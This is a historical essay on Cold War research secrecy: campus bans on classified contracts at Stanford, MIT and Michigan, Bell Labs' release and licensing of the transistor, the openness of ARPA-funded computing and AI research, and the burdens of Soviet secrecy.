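In 1966 Stanford's administration admitted that the electronics laboratories had been running a surveillance study for the CIA for eight years. A faculty committee spent the next year looking at secret research on campus and found little evidence that it had eroded academic values. Few other universities have tried to check the effects of secrecy. But the committee could easily have missed the people whom secrecy affected most, because foreigners and others who could not get clearances may never have joined the projects.

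On 9 April 1969 students began a nine-day occupation of the Applied Electronics Laboratory. The engineering dean announced that his school would take no more classified contracts, and on 24 April the faculty senate adopted a policy that effectively banned such contracts from the whole campus.

The trustees decided SRI's future separately. Most members of a faculty-student committee wanted to sell the institute to itself and bar it from chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other "morally offensive" research. A minority wanted Stanford to take control and redirect its work. SRI's staff strongly opposed both plans. In May the trustees voted to give up the institute without restricting its research, arguing that special limits would cripple it.

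### MIT's split decision

MIT's president, Howard Johnson, asked a panel under William Pounds, dean of the management school, to review both special laboratories. The panel recommended keeping them but moving them gradually toward social problems and reducing secrecy, according to the MIT faculty committee report *In the Public Interest* (2002). In October 1969, The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported that Johnson was not sure MIT could find the money for these changes, and that MIT might otherwise have to cut ties with the laboratories. He also said that MIT would not renew its guidance contract for the Navy's Polaris and Poseidon missiles.

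The executive committee of MIT's governing board meanwhile barred new work on systems "intended for operational deployment as military weapons". The Instrumentation Laboratory could hardly continue under this rule, and its founder, Charles Stark Draper, retired after challenging it. In May 1970 Johnson announced that MIT would give up the Instrumentation Laboratory and keep Lincoln. Both laboratories did secret research, and MIT distinguished between them by how close their work came to a finished weapon. The Instrumentation Laboratory took Draper's name and became independent on 1 July 1973.

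### Michigan and Willow Run

In the 1950s a University of Michigan faculty committee could not "agree on any basic justification" for the university's weapons research at Willow Run. Rohde writes that the committee still recommended keeping the laboratories because the money was too good to give up.

In 1968 the university's governing board, the Regents, barred research whose specific purpose was to kill or incapacitate people. According to Rohde, the new rules also restricted secrecy, and Willow Run's contracts did not meet them. The student newspaper, the Michigan Daily, gave a different account at the time. *'U' faculty responds to regents* (1972) noted that the 1968 policy did not mention classified results, and Robinson wrote later that year that the university had seldom enforced the policy.

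*The big 'U' and the big war* (Robinson, 1972) describes how the faculty assembly first voted to refuse all classified federal research. When administrators asked about research for companies, the assembly proposed refusing any contract, public or private, that delayed publication for more than about a year. The Regents rejected this proposal and in March 1972 approved the one-year limit only for classified federal work, exempting Willow Run until the university could part with it.

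The exemption covered nearly all the classified work. Elsewhere on campus, ten professors were working on four classified projects worth about $336,000. The university gave up Willow Run later that year.

The faculty and the Regents disagreed about what the rule was for. At a meeting reported in the Michigan Daily, the assembly's chairman, Warren Norman, said that the proposal was justified whatever one thought of the Vietnam War. Regent Robert Brown thought it turned a response to one war into permanent policy, and asked what would happen if an enemy invaded. Norman replied that a declared emergency would override many university rules.

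### What happened to the work

Many protesters hoped to reduce military research, but there is little evidence that the universities' decisions did so. At Stanford, one electronics laboratory closed, but 25 of its staff moved to SRI and took $800,000 in contracts with them. Six others went into business for themselves.

Willow Run became the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan. The Pentagon had sponsored two-thirds of its work in 1970 and still provided two-thirds of its research money in 1981, according to The Michigan Daily's *Defense work continues at lab* (1981). The laboratory had not converted to civilian research, though the share does not show whether the amount of military funding had grown or shrunk. In a souvenir history, Draper Laboratory (1998) celebrated its work on the Navy's submarine missiles alongside Apollo. It also described the years after the Cold War as difficult,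 which suggests that it had continued to depend heavily on military customers.

The universities also kept some ties to the laboratories that left. In February 1973, within months of Willow Run's departure, Michigan faculty and students were working with its staff on an unclassified urban planning study, according to The Michigan Daily's *'U' and Willow Run* (1973). By 2002 Draper was supporting 50 to 60 MIT graduate students.

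Rohde argues that closing Willow Run did not make the nation more vulnerable. That may be true, but it does not show that the country could do without the research, because the laboratory continued it under another name. Rohde also finds that security funding returned to campuses in the 1980s on a much smaller scale. The bans may have contributed, but so may the Mansfield Amendment, a 1969 law that limited what the Pentagon could fund.

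The bans therefore worked much better for people who objected to secrecy on campus than for those who objected to the weapons. A university can keep its laboratories open by sending secret work elsewhere, but others can still build the weapons.

### The arguments on each side

Frederick Terman, who had built up engineering at Stanford, argued that academic freedom included a professor's freedom to choose secret research. He pointed out that Harvard banned classified work but let its professors do it as consultants or through MIT. "Some would call this hypocrisy, others expediency," he said. Stanford's 1967 committee added that keeping students out of secret projects was paternalistic. William Rambo, who ran the electronics laboratories, thought the secrecy was exaggerated. He said that most of the building was open to anyone and that its guard was elderly and unarmed.

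Willow Run's defenders also argued from public duty. They said that a university was a better place for such research than a company seeking profits, and that Michigan would otherwise lose access to the newest technology. MIT's 2002 committee accepted part of this case, writing that classified programmes can deteriorate without rigorous outside review and that professors with clearances can provide it.

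But the committee opposed secret research on campus, mainly because of its effects on the rest of the university. Foreign students and colleagues could not enter some laboratories, and department heads would need clearances to judge their own staff. The government might classify a student's open thesis halfway through. Even an unclassified paper might need official review because one of its authors also did secret work. These burdens would fall largely on people who had never chosen secret research, which is the best answer to Terman's appeal to individual freedom.

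Rohde objects that military money changes which questions scientists ask. Willow Run set aside $250,000 from its surveillance contract for grants to campus faculty, and psychologists and philosophers recast their research to suit it. Pentagon officials called this "painting projects blue". A ban on secrecy does little about this, because most such research is open.

### Four kinds of rule

The simplest rule is a general ban, such as Stanford's. A narrower rule covers only students' work. The University of Louisville's *Classified or Sensitive Research* keeps secrecy out of courses and theses but allows rare exceptions for other research. This protects students' degrees, although professors whose best work is secret may have little they can teach.

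Other universities put secret work in a separate laboratory. MIT sent its classified electronics research to Lincoln Laboratory in the 1950s, and its 2002 committee recommended that professors keep using off-campus sites. This protects the campus, but the university may have little say over what the laboratory does. Michigan now plans to build a $1.25 billion computing facility with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Los Alamos will have 85 percent of the space, and Rohde reports that Michigan officials admit they will probably not know what it does there.

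The last option is to judge each contract separately. The University of California normally refuses limits on publication but lets the head of a campus make exceptions for national security. Such a rule lets a university respond to an emergency, but it can also loosen gradually. The Minnesota Daily reported in 2026 that a vice president at the University of Minnesota can now approve projects that might exclude people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and that only the most restrictive projects go to a full committee. Administrators said the old process had discouraged researchers from pursuing some opportunities.

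### How Stanford's rule turns contracts away

Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969), last revised in 2016, applies to companies as well as the government. It treats a project as secret if any one of three conditions holds:

1. The university cannot freely publish all the documents that set up the project.
2. The sponsor is likely to restrict publication for longer than the 90 days it may need to check for confidential information.
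3. The project depends so heavily on confidential data that a researcher without access "would be unable to participate fully in all of the intellectually significant portions".

If the Air Force offered to pay for radar research but required its approval for every paper, the contract would fail the second test, because the Air Force could block a paper indefinitely. If it dropped that requirement but supplied essential data that only US citizens may see, the contract would fail the third test, because a Chinese or French student in the group could not participate fully. Stanford University's *Openness in Research Checklist* has reviewers check for citizenship limits and for meetings that only Americans may attend.

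The policy allows one or more investigators to use controlled information if it is peripheral and the rest of the group can do without it. It also permits some longer delays, such as up to 24 months for multi-site clinical trials. The third test is the most useful part of the rule because it catches contracts that allow publication but divide a research group by nationality.

### Why the bans helped universities in the 1980s

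By the time officials tried to restrict unclassified research, many universities had decided not to do classified work. *US Reverses Policy on Research Rules* (1985), an article in Harvard's student newspaper, reported that Harvard and many others rejected all classified and restricted proposals. This cost Harvard little, because the Pentagon paid for only a small part of its government research. Refusal cost MIT more, and its 2002 committee recalled that giving up the Instrumentation Laboratory had "severe financial consequences".

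That history made it easier to believe the presidents of Caltech, MIT and Stanford when they warned in 1984 that they would probably refuse research on the Pentagon's terms. It also strengthened the 1985 directive, because an official who classified a project at a university that banned classified work risked losing the researchers.

This advantage had limits. The government could still take secret work to Lincoln, Draper or SRI, so a refusal hindered it most when a project needed particular professors and their graduate students. MIT also warned in 2002 that the government had occasionally classified the results of open research after the fact. A campus ban on secret contracts cannot prevent this when the government has paid for the research.

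## How corporate laboratories handled military classification

Universities could turn away secret work partly because others, including large companies, would do it. These companies are the closest Cold War parallel to the firms that now develop AI, because they paid for much of their own research and had commercial reasons for secrecy. In the best-known case, the armed forces could have tried to classify the transistor in 1948 but left it unclassified.

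### Six months of company secrecy

Bell Telephone Laboratories was the research arm of American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T), which ran most of the country's telephone network. In December 1947 its physicists John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first working transistor, a small device that switches and amplifies electric current. AT&T paid for the work because its growing long-distance network would otherwise need huge numbers of relays and amplifiers.

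Mervin Kelly, a senior Bell executive, copied the secrecy procedures of the wartime atomic bomb project. *The Break from Bell* (Hoddeson, 2002) reports that he declared the transistor "Bell Labs confidential", gave it a code name and told its inventors, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, to concentrate on patent applications. They could not publish or speak about it for the first half of 1948.

This was trade secrecy, meant to keep competitors from making the discovery first. The main competitor was Karl Lark-Horovitz's group at Purdue University, which had Army Signal Corps funding for its work on the semiconductor germanium. In January Brattain listened to a Purdue physicist describe almost exactly the right experiment, agreed that it would be a good one, and quickly walked away. *RCA History* recounts that Lark-Horovitz asked Bardeen and Brattain during a visit to Purdue whether they had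 any suggestions for making an amplifier from semiconductors.

Bell's managers also feared classification, even though the Pentagon had not directly funded the invention, according to Mowery's *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (2011). It is not obvious what legal power the military would have used, but one possibility was a secrecy order on the patent application. Bell knew these orders well, since wartime ones had delayed 27 of the 110 patents that its solid-state physicists published by 1952. Bell also did a great deal of military work, so it had good reason not to quarrel with the military.

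### The briefing of June 1948

On 23 June 1948 Ralph Bown, Bell's director of research, demonstrated the transistor to a group of officers. He told them Bell would give the press the same demonstration the following week, but did not ask permission. "They had to take action if they wanted to stop it," Brattain recalled in an interview quoted in PBS's *Telling the Military* (1999). Some officers thought the device should stay secret until people better understood what it could do, but nobody raised an objection with Bell. The company announced the transistor on 30 June.

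Hoddeson describes a more formal process, in which Bell felt obliged to get a military release. Bardeen and Brattain sent a letter to Physical Review and asked the editor to hold it until they knew the device would not be classified, which they learned in June. The accounts agree that no classification order came. If PBS is right that Bown made openness the default and gave the officers a week to argue against it, their silence is only weak evidence that they weighed the matter and chose openness.

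Secrecy would probably not have lasted long anyway. At the June demonstration, William Shockley, who led Bell's semiconductor group, asked an Army scientist whether Purdue had already discovered the effect and the military had made it top secret. The scientist said no, but thought Purdue was probably only six months away. On 13 August, two physicists in Paris, Heinrich Welker and Herbert Mataré, applied for a patent on a similar device.

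### What stayed secret

The question of whether to classify the transistor came up again as companies prepared to make it in quantity, because the military wanted secrecy but also needed more than one supplier. The device and its physics stayed public, but the military kept secret how it used transistors and, for a time, some of the manufacturing processes.

In September 1951 Bell held a symposium on military uses of the transistor for 139 people from industry, 121 from the armed forces and 41 from universities. The speakers explained what transistors could do but not how to make them. The military then paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings.

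It is hard to tell how much of the silence about manufacturing was due to the military. Bell had its own reasons to protect its methods, and kept a powerful technique for purifying germanium to itself for almost two years. The military needed several suppliers, so it had a strong reason to want production methods to spread. By 1953 the Pentagon was paying for trial production lines at five companies, including AT&T, General Electric and RCA.

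### Teaching competitors to make transistors

Bell taught manufacturing at a second meeting, in April 1952. According to the Computer History Museum's *1952*, more than 100 people from 40 companies came for nine days and toured the transistor plant that Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary, ran in Allentown, Pennsylvania. Bell published the material in volumes that engineers called "Ma Bell's Cookbook". Some of the lessons soon went out of date because they covered the point-contact transistor, which Shockley's junction design was about to replace.

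*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) sets out the terms of the transistor licence. A company paid a non-refundable advance of $25,000 on its royalties. The royalty was 5 percent of a transistor's net selling price in 1950 and 2 percent from 1953. Hearing-aid makers paid nothing, in honour of Alexander Graham Bell's work for deaf people.

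AT&T had several motives for this generosity. In January 1949 the Justice Department had filed an antitrust suit to separate it from Western Electric, and high licence fees would have drawn attention to its market power. The military also encouraged Bell to spread the technology. Jack Morton, who led Bell's transistor development, argued that the company would learn from improvements made elsewhere.

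Nagler and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. They compared 72 transistor patents with patents from the same year and field that had received the same number of citations before 1952. After the meeting and the start of standard licensing, citations of the transistor patents rose by about 135 percent relative to the comparison group. Firms that had attended a symposium increased their citations most relative to their size, but about two-thirds of the total increase came from firms that had not attended.

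No ordinary patent closely matches the transistor, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. But Nagler and colleagues also compared citations of the same Bell patents from different industries, and found a strong rise only outside telecommunications, where AT&T did not control the market. They could not tell whether licensing produced new inventions or only made them happen sooner, and they could not fully separate the effect of the licences from that of the teaching. The patents had been public since 1950 and 1951, so the study shows what happened when firms gained permission and instruction to use knowledge they could already read. If the military had classified the transistor, firms would have had no access to that knowledge, as well as no licences or teaching.

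### The consent decree of 1956

The Defense Department relied on Bell's research, so it wanted AT&T kept whole. According to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), the department's support helped AT&T get the antitrust suit against it frozen in early 1952 because of the Korean War. Later, Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson told the attorney general that splitting off Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

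AT&T and the Justice Department reached a settlement on 24 January 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license all its existing patents free of charge, except to three large companies that already had exchange agreements with it. This opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of those in force in the United States. AT&T also had to stay out of businesses other than telecommunications, except for government work. Patent licensing became one of the main remedies because the Pentagon wanted to protect AT&T as a weapons contractor. A House subcommittee later condemned the settlement because it left AT&T's equipment monopoly in place.

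Watzinger and colleagues compared 4,533 of the Bell patents with about 70,000 similar patents. Over the first five years, other companies' citations of the Bell patents rose by 17 percent. The increase was 32 percent among young and small companies and individual inventors, and about 6 percent among large, old companies. The increase began in 1955, which is consistent with AT&T's proposal of compulsory licensing in 1954.

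Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues found no increase in innovation in telecommunications, the industry the suit was about. AT&T's telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric, so a competitor with free access to the patents had hardly anyone to sell to. In the published version of the study (2020), they again found a lasting increase in innovation, but only in other markets.

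The decree did not produce a further jump in citations of the transistor patents, even though royalties fell to zero. Companies had been able to license those patents on standard terms since 1952, and access seems to have mattered more to them than price.

### Secret and open work in one company

Bell Laboratories worked on about a thousand military projects during the Second World War, including radar and cipher machines. Afterwards it ran Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, and led the development of the Army's Nike missiles, which were designed to shoot down aircraft and, later, ballistic missiles. It did much of the missile work at Whippany, New Jersey, away from the transistor group at Murray Hill. Separate sites let a company guard one site without checking everyone who entered the others.

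IBM had a similar division. In the 1950s it supplied more than fifty large computers for SAGE, an air-defence network that used radar data to direct fighter aircraft. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory supervised the design, and IBM built the machines at Kingston, New York, while its older factory at Endicott made office equipment.

The general techniques spread more easily than the military details. IBM's commercial computers also used magnetic-core memory, which MIT had developed for the machine that preceded SAGE, and IBM drew on its SAGE experience to build a reservation system for American Airlines. Mowery points out that IBM's dominance of commercial computing rested on the sales and manufacturing skills it had built up in office machines as well as on its military contracts.

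Hughes Aircraft, which made radar and missiles, also brought technology from open work into a military business. SMECC's *Duplicating Ma Bell's Cooking* reports that Hughes became eager to use junction transistors after the 1951 symposium, signed a patent agreement with Bell and set up a team to learn the technology. An engineer from an abandoned transistor project at Hughes later helped invent a tiny glass diode that became an industry standard. A military contractor could thus build secret equipment from published technology and also sell components openly.

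Clearances gave the government influence over whom these companies employed. In 1953 the Navy withdrew the clearance of William Greene, an engineer who managed a military contractor, over alleged Communist associations, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court ruled for him in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), because neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised a procedure that denied him the chance to confront his accusers. A large company with civilian business could move an employee who lost clearance to unclassified work, but a firm that depended on secret contracts had few other jobs to offer. The overall effect on hiring is hard to establish, because people who expected to be refused clearance may never have applied.

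The effect of classification on publication depended on the project. Once the transistor was public, Bardeen and Brattain lectured around the country with demonstrations Bell had prepared, but engineers on classified projects were not free to give such lectures about their work.

### How trade secrecy differed from classification

Bell could end its secrecy whenever it chose, and did so once it had filed its patents. By contrast, a company cannot lift a government classification, and an employee who discloses classified information may go to prison. Trade secrecy also did not bind outsiders, so researchers at Purdue could have published the same discovery at any time.

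Companies found it harder to keep trade secrets when employees changed jobs. In the early 1950s Gordon Teal left Bell for Texas Instruments, and Shockley later left to found his own company in California. Stanford sent a young faculty member, James Gibbons, to Shockley's firm to learn how to make silicon devices and bring the techniques back to the university. If the work had been classified, Gibbons would have needed a clearance and could have taught it only to students who also had one.

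Companies sometimes guarded know-how from one another even when the government wanted them to share it. In 1987 American chip makers founded a consortium called SEMATECH. The federal government paid half of its $200 million annual budget. Competitors were originally supposed to share sensitive manufacturing methods, but they never did, and the consortium turned to joint work with equipment suppliers.

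### Openness and military purchasing

Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel who had earlier worked for Shockley, credited the antitrust suit with allowing independent chip makers "to really get started". The citation studies partly support him by showing that access to Bell's patents helped small and new firms.

These firms also needed customers. By 1952 Western Electric and a few others had made about 90,000 point-contact transistors, most of which went to the military, according to History of Computer Communications. The armed forces mattered even more to the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip. Mowery gives these figures for American sales:

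| Year | Government share of sales | Total sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1962 | 100% | $4 million |
| 1965 | 55% | $79 million |
| 1969 | 36% | $413 million |
| 1974 | 20% | $1,204 million |
| 1978 | 10% | $2,080 million |

The early orders gave firms practice, and each doubling of the total number of devices made cut production costs by 20 to 30 percent, until ordinary businesses could afford them. Government purchasing seems to have helped new firms more than research grants did. In 1959 new firms received only 22 percent of federal research contracts for semiconductors but made 63 percent of the industry's sales. Texas Instruments developed its integrated circuit mostly with its own money because it expected large military orders.

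Military purchasing also spread knowledge. The armed forces did not want a weapon to depend on one factory, so they required a second company able to make an identical part. Firms therefore had to exchange designs and enough of their production methods for the copies to match. This makes the effects of openness difficult to separate from those of military demand.

Access and orders did not guarantee success either. Holbrook, Cohen and colleagues (2000) studied four early semiconductor firms and traced their very different results to their technical goals and their ability to connect research with manufacturing. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) argue more broadly that no single policy or industrial structure is best in all circumstances.

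Foreign companies could buy Bell's licences too. Sony applied for one in 1953 and later sold more than 1.5 million of its pocket radios. Openness therefore helps to explain why so many firms entered the industry, but not why American firms led it at first. Military spending better explains that lead, because the United States spent much more on semiconductor research than European governments did, and more of its money went to companies developing products.

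## Why military-funded computing and AI research stayed mostly open

AT&T had paid to develop the transistor, which limited the armed forces' control over it. The Pentagon had a stronger claim over early AI because it funded much of the university research. Officials could have classified that work but mostly left it open. Historians and participants have suggested several reasons, and nearly all of them are consistent with what happened in the 1960s. The best evidence for choosing among them therefore comes from comparing projects where different reasons applied, and from later years when conditions changed.

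### What ARPA paid for

The government created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and added "Defense" to the name in 1972, making it DARPA. Its computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), opened in 1962 with a budget of $9 million. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the budget grew to $15 million in 1965 and $23 million in 1970. Within two years of the office's founding, ARPA was giving computer science more money than all other federal agencies combined. The National Science Foundation was the obvious civilian alternative, but in 1967 its computing office spent $11.3 million of its $12.8 million on computer services for campuses.

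According to *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of a later DARPA programme, most of IPTO's money went to a few institutions, including MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. MIT's Project MAC received $25 million between 1963 and 1970, an average of more than $3 million a year, or over a fifth of the office's 1965 budget. The project centred on time-sharing, in which a computer switches between many users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves. About $1 million went to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

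IPTO also supported computer graphics research at the University of Utah and funded the ARPANET, a network that linked 4 sites in 1970 and 23 a year later. It helped pay for Douglas Engelbart's work on the mouse and on-screen windows at SRI, which Stanford then owned.

Researchers showed much of this work in public. Engelbart demonstrated his system at a computer conference in 1968, and Robert Kahn, an engineer who later ran IPTO, organised a demonstration of the ARPANET at an international conference in October 1972. IPTO held yearly meetings where its contractors debated their results, and separate ones for graduate students. The National Research Council thought IPTO's methods spread faster because many of these students had to find jobs elsewhere.

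### The managers and their aims

IPTO's first director, J. C. R. Licklider, was a psychologist who wanted people and computers to solve problems together. DARPA's own short history, *Information Processing Techniques Office*, credits his vision with guiding the office's investments. He justified Project MAC to the military as research on command and control, the systems through which commanders direct their forces, but he had much wider uses in mind.

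Most of his colleagues and successors were researchers on short appointments, and a programme manager needed approval from only two superiors for a project. Allen Newell, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon, later said of ARPA's grants, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with".

People with these habits had little reason to ask for secrecy, although several had come from military research. Licklider had worked on air defence, and two later directors, Ivan Sutherland and Lawrence Roberts, came from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which did secret work. Roberts remembered that his group's work there was far ahead of what anyone was using, yet "no matter what we did we could not get it known". He did not blame classification, but the difficulty of getting the work known was one reason he wanted to build a network.

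Norberg (1997), in *DARPA's IPTO had Formidable Reputation*, puts more weight on military needs, saying that IPTO chose its programmes to solve bottlenecks in command and control. This is compatible with Licklider's wider aims, because commanders and scientists both wanted quick, shared access to computers. The managers could therefore serve the military without giving up their own interests.

George Heilmeier, who came from industry and became DARPA's director in 1975, mocked the agency as "NSF West" and insisted that projects have milestones and military uses. He cut research on speech recognition when it missed its targets, and supported a simulated Navy command centre. AI researchers lost money and freedom, but Heilmeier did not demand secrecy.

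During the same decade, Kahn and Vinton Cerf developed the protocols that let separate networks exchange data. The military adopted these as a standard in 1980, and they became the basis of the public internet. The early managers' values help explain why ARPA built a research community that shared its results, but the openness survived under a director who did not hold those values.

### The Mansfield Amendment and the basic-research budget

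The Pentagon divides its research spending into numbered categories, including 6.1 for basic research and 6.2 for "exploratory development". All of IPTO's early work was in 6.1. The Pentagon's 1987 rules on fundamental research can't explain IPTO's early openness because they came 25 years later, but officials may already have seen less need to guard 6.1 work.

The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 offers a test of this explanation. It barred the military from funding research without a "direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function or operations". Roland and Shiman call it a ban on basic research, but the wording the National Research Council quotes is narrower, since a basic project could continue if officials showed a military connection. Congress repealed the amendment the following year, but the Pentagon kept many of the changes it had made. Roberts recalled that IPTO had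 to produce much more paperwork, and that its submissions to Congress on AI stressed possible uses over theory.

Money then moved from basic research (budget category 6.1) to applied research (6.2), and the National Science Foundation took over funding for much of the basic work. Both histories describe a clear shift towards applications but disagree about its timing. The National Research Council puts applied work at more than half of IPTO's budget by the early 1970s, while Roland and Shiman put it at about 40 percent then and 58 percent in fiscal 1980.

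The basic-research label was probably more useful for defending budgets than for preventing classification. If the label had kept the work open, this shift should have led to more secrecy, but Kahn demonstrated the ARPANET, then one of IPTO's large application projects, to an international audience in 1972.

### Campus protests and the ILLIAC IV

University bans on secret research cannot explain how this openness began, because Project MAC started in 1963, several years before most of the bans. Open computing research also took place off campus. Engelbart worked at SRI, and a private company, Bolt, Beranek and Newman, built the ARPANET.

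The ILLIAC IV shows that students could object to a military computer even when the research behind it was open. It was an early parallel computer, which splits a problem among many processors working at the same time. The University of Illinois designed it with IPTO funding, and Burroughs built it under a large contract. It went to NASA's Ames Research Center in California instead of the Illinois campus, where students had protested against its military uses. Roland and Shiman describe it as the world's fastest computer until it shut down in 1981.

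The protesters worried about what the Pentagon would compute, and publishing the design did not address that. By the 1970s, the bans may have helped preserve existing openness, since only a few university groups could do AI research.

### Codebreaking computers and chip design

Computing was much less open when its purpose was codebreaking. In 1946 the Navy in effect turned its wartime cryptography organisation into a private company, Engineering Research Associates, in Minnesota. The company mostly built machines to order, and one participant recalled that "it was not a university atmosphere." The Navy had an obvious reason to hide which foreign codes it could break.

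Secrecy about a computer's use did not always stop the technology from spreading, because the government could protect its codes and bomb calculations while companies reused much of the engineering. The National Security Agency paid IBM to develop better memories and supercomputer designs, and IBM built a supercomputer called Stretch for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. IBM made seven more, and half of the Stretch machines it sold were used for nuclear weapons work. Seymour Cray, later a famous supercomputer designer, got his first job at Engineering Research Associates, whose engineers became the foundation of Minnesota's computer industry.

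The codebreaking company was close to a secret operation, but it also differed from ARPA's projects in having no students and working to a customer's specifications. Comparing them therefore can't show which difference mattered.

Microchip research offers a closer comparison. Around 1980 the Pentagon's VHSIC programme, whose director had proposed limits on publication and foreign researchers, was paying industry to develop faster chips for weapons. Meanwhile, DARPA was supporting university research on designing chips with very large numbers of components. Carver Mead of Caltech and Lynn Conway of Xerox wrote a standard textbook on the subject. When Conway taught a course at MIT, students sent their designs away electronically and had working chips within weeks. DARPA then funded a service that let other researchers have chips made in the same way.

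Both Pentagon programmes dealt with advanced chips, but the restrictions applied to the one closer to weapons and factory methods. This suggests that how close the research was to use mattered more than its subject. DARPA's habit of working with universities probably also contributed to the difference.

### Students, foreign ideas and civilian suppliers

Federal agencies provided the vast majority of funding for university computing research, and this money also paid for training students. ARPA's contracts ran for several years, long enough for a student to finish a doctorate. If ARPA had classified the work, many students could not have joined a project or published a thesis from it.

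The clearest official statement of this argument came much later, in the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984). Its panel of Pentagon advisers counted fewer than ten first-rank university programmes in machine intelligence. The panel wanted the Pentagon to support more of them, and to give research projects "the minimum classification level possible" so that academics would take part. The report is good evidence of what advisers thought in 1984, but it does not show that Licklider reasoned the same way in 1962.

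ARPA also benefited from foreign research. In October 1967 Roberts presented his plans for a network at an open symposium. There he learned more about packet switching, which divides a message into pieces that can travel by different routes. Donald Davies in Britain and Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation had each developed it independently. A secret project might have missed this exchange, but that does not prove that officials kept the work open to attract foreigners.

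There is more direct evidence that the Pentagon wanted to build up a civilian industry. ARPA worked hard to get its results into commercial products because the Pentagon expected to gain from a larger computer industry. IBM was unwilling to modify its machines for Project MAC, so MIT turned to General Electric. By 1967, 20 firms were competing in a $20 million market for time-sharing services, and Project MAC's early results had helped convince IBM to follow.

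The military came to need civilian suppliers. A Westinghouse executive said of the late 1970s that no American weapon had electronics as sophisticated as those in video games. Keeping its computing research secret would have made it harder for the Pentagon to draw on the civilian market.

### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA began a programme explicitly aimed at putting AI into military systems. The plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), proposed a driverless reconnaissance vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. It budgeted $50 million for fiscal 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986. Kahn, by then IPTO's director, wanted mainly to support general research, but his superior, Robert Cooper, insisted on military applications because he thought Congress would not pay for the programme without them.

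DARPA still planned to leave most of the basic technology work unclassified. But it planned for industry to build the military applications, and wrote that the emphasis on companies would provide "a significant control of the leakage of information" to other countries. Companies' own secrecy would thus serve some of the purpose of classification. DARPA gave other reasons for using industry, including the fear of draining computer science departments of staff.

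Richard DeLauer, the under secretary who in 1984 dropped the Pentagon's attempt to control unclassified papers, had also backed Strategic Computing and commissioned the Defense Science Board's study. Strategic Computing needed the universities' AI researchers, so he had a practical reason to avoid a fight with the universities, though this may not have been why he dropped the attempt.

Publication limits later caused a dispute over the history of the programme. DARPA hired Alex Roland and Philip Shiman of Duke University to write it. Duke wanted them to be free to report what they found, while DARPA's agents wanted a manuscript they could accept. The second contract, signed in 1995, required "approval of Buyer" before any publication. DARPA later withdrew its support, and Roland ended the contract early and published the book with MIT Press. He did not think the agency was hiding anything.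 The case concerned historians, not AI research, but it shows how an ordinary purchasing contract can restrict unclassified work even when nobody has judged the work dangerous.

### Which reasons depended on AI being far from use

The applications in the 1983 plan were much further off than their descriptions suggested. The Defense Science Board contrasted a laboratory demonstration that had 100 rules and a day to respond with a life-or-death military system that might need 10,000 rules and an answer within a second. The vehicle's vision system would have needed computers hundreds or thousands of times faster than ordinary machines of the time. Panel members disagreed about how soon any of this would work.

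The programme later turned to supercomputers and networks for numerical calculation, which *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls "a far stretch from advancing machine intelligence". It was therefore never a proper test of whether DARPA would have kept AI research open once the results could win battles.

The freedom of Licklider's researchers depended heavily on this distance from practical use. Officials could let them publish almost anything because a rival could not soon do much with it, and the researchers lost some independence as soon as Heilmeier demanded practical results. The basic-research label offers even less protection as a technology matures, because it covers only work without a specific use.

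The armed forces still need trained people and civilian suppliers once AI becomes useful, and may well need more of both. But the argument about students is weaker where universities no longer do the leading work, and companies now fund and build the most capable AI models. The argument about suppliers still applies to those companies, but it gives the Pentagon a reason to want good products on the market, not necessarily published research. DARPA's 1983 plan had already treated the two differently, leaving most of the basic science unclassified and counting on companies to keep the engineering in the United States.

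## What secrecy cost Soviet science and computing

The Pentagon let researchers publish most of the computing work it paid for, whereas the Soviet Union did not officially announce that it had high-speed digital computers until 1955. William Carey believed controls had weakened Soviet science, and Corson's panel thought secrecy slowed Soviet designers. Computing is a good test of these views, but the effect of secrecy is hard to isolate because Soviet computing also suffered from scarce parts, central planning and rivalry between ministries.

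### Secrecy in a research institute

Soviet workplaces had a security office, usually called the First Department. *The materiality of secrets* (Siddiqi, 2023) traces its rules to a 47-page manual from March 1948. The office answered to the institute's director but also dealt directly with the state security ministry, later the KGB. It kept secret papers in rooms with barred windows and had its own typists. Staff signed an oath and filled in forms that tracked each document from registration to destruction.

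The secrecy rules often protected documents more than the knowledge in them. In September 1954 an engineer at a rocket institute near Moscow lost two copies of a report on testing a missile guidance system. A commission found that the report, although stamped secret, contained nothing secret. The institute kept looking and extended the search to at least three other institutions, but never found the copies.

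In 1969 engineers came back from a machine-tool exhibition in Paris and had ordinary typists type their 350-page report. A new order had just made such reports secret, so the First Department told the engineers to write it out again by hand for typists who handled secret documents. It dropped this demand only under pressure from the head of the institute, and then stamped the back of every page. Anecdotes like this do not show how much working time secrecy consumed overall.

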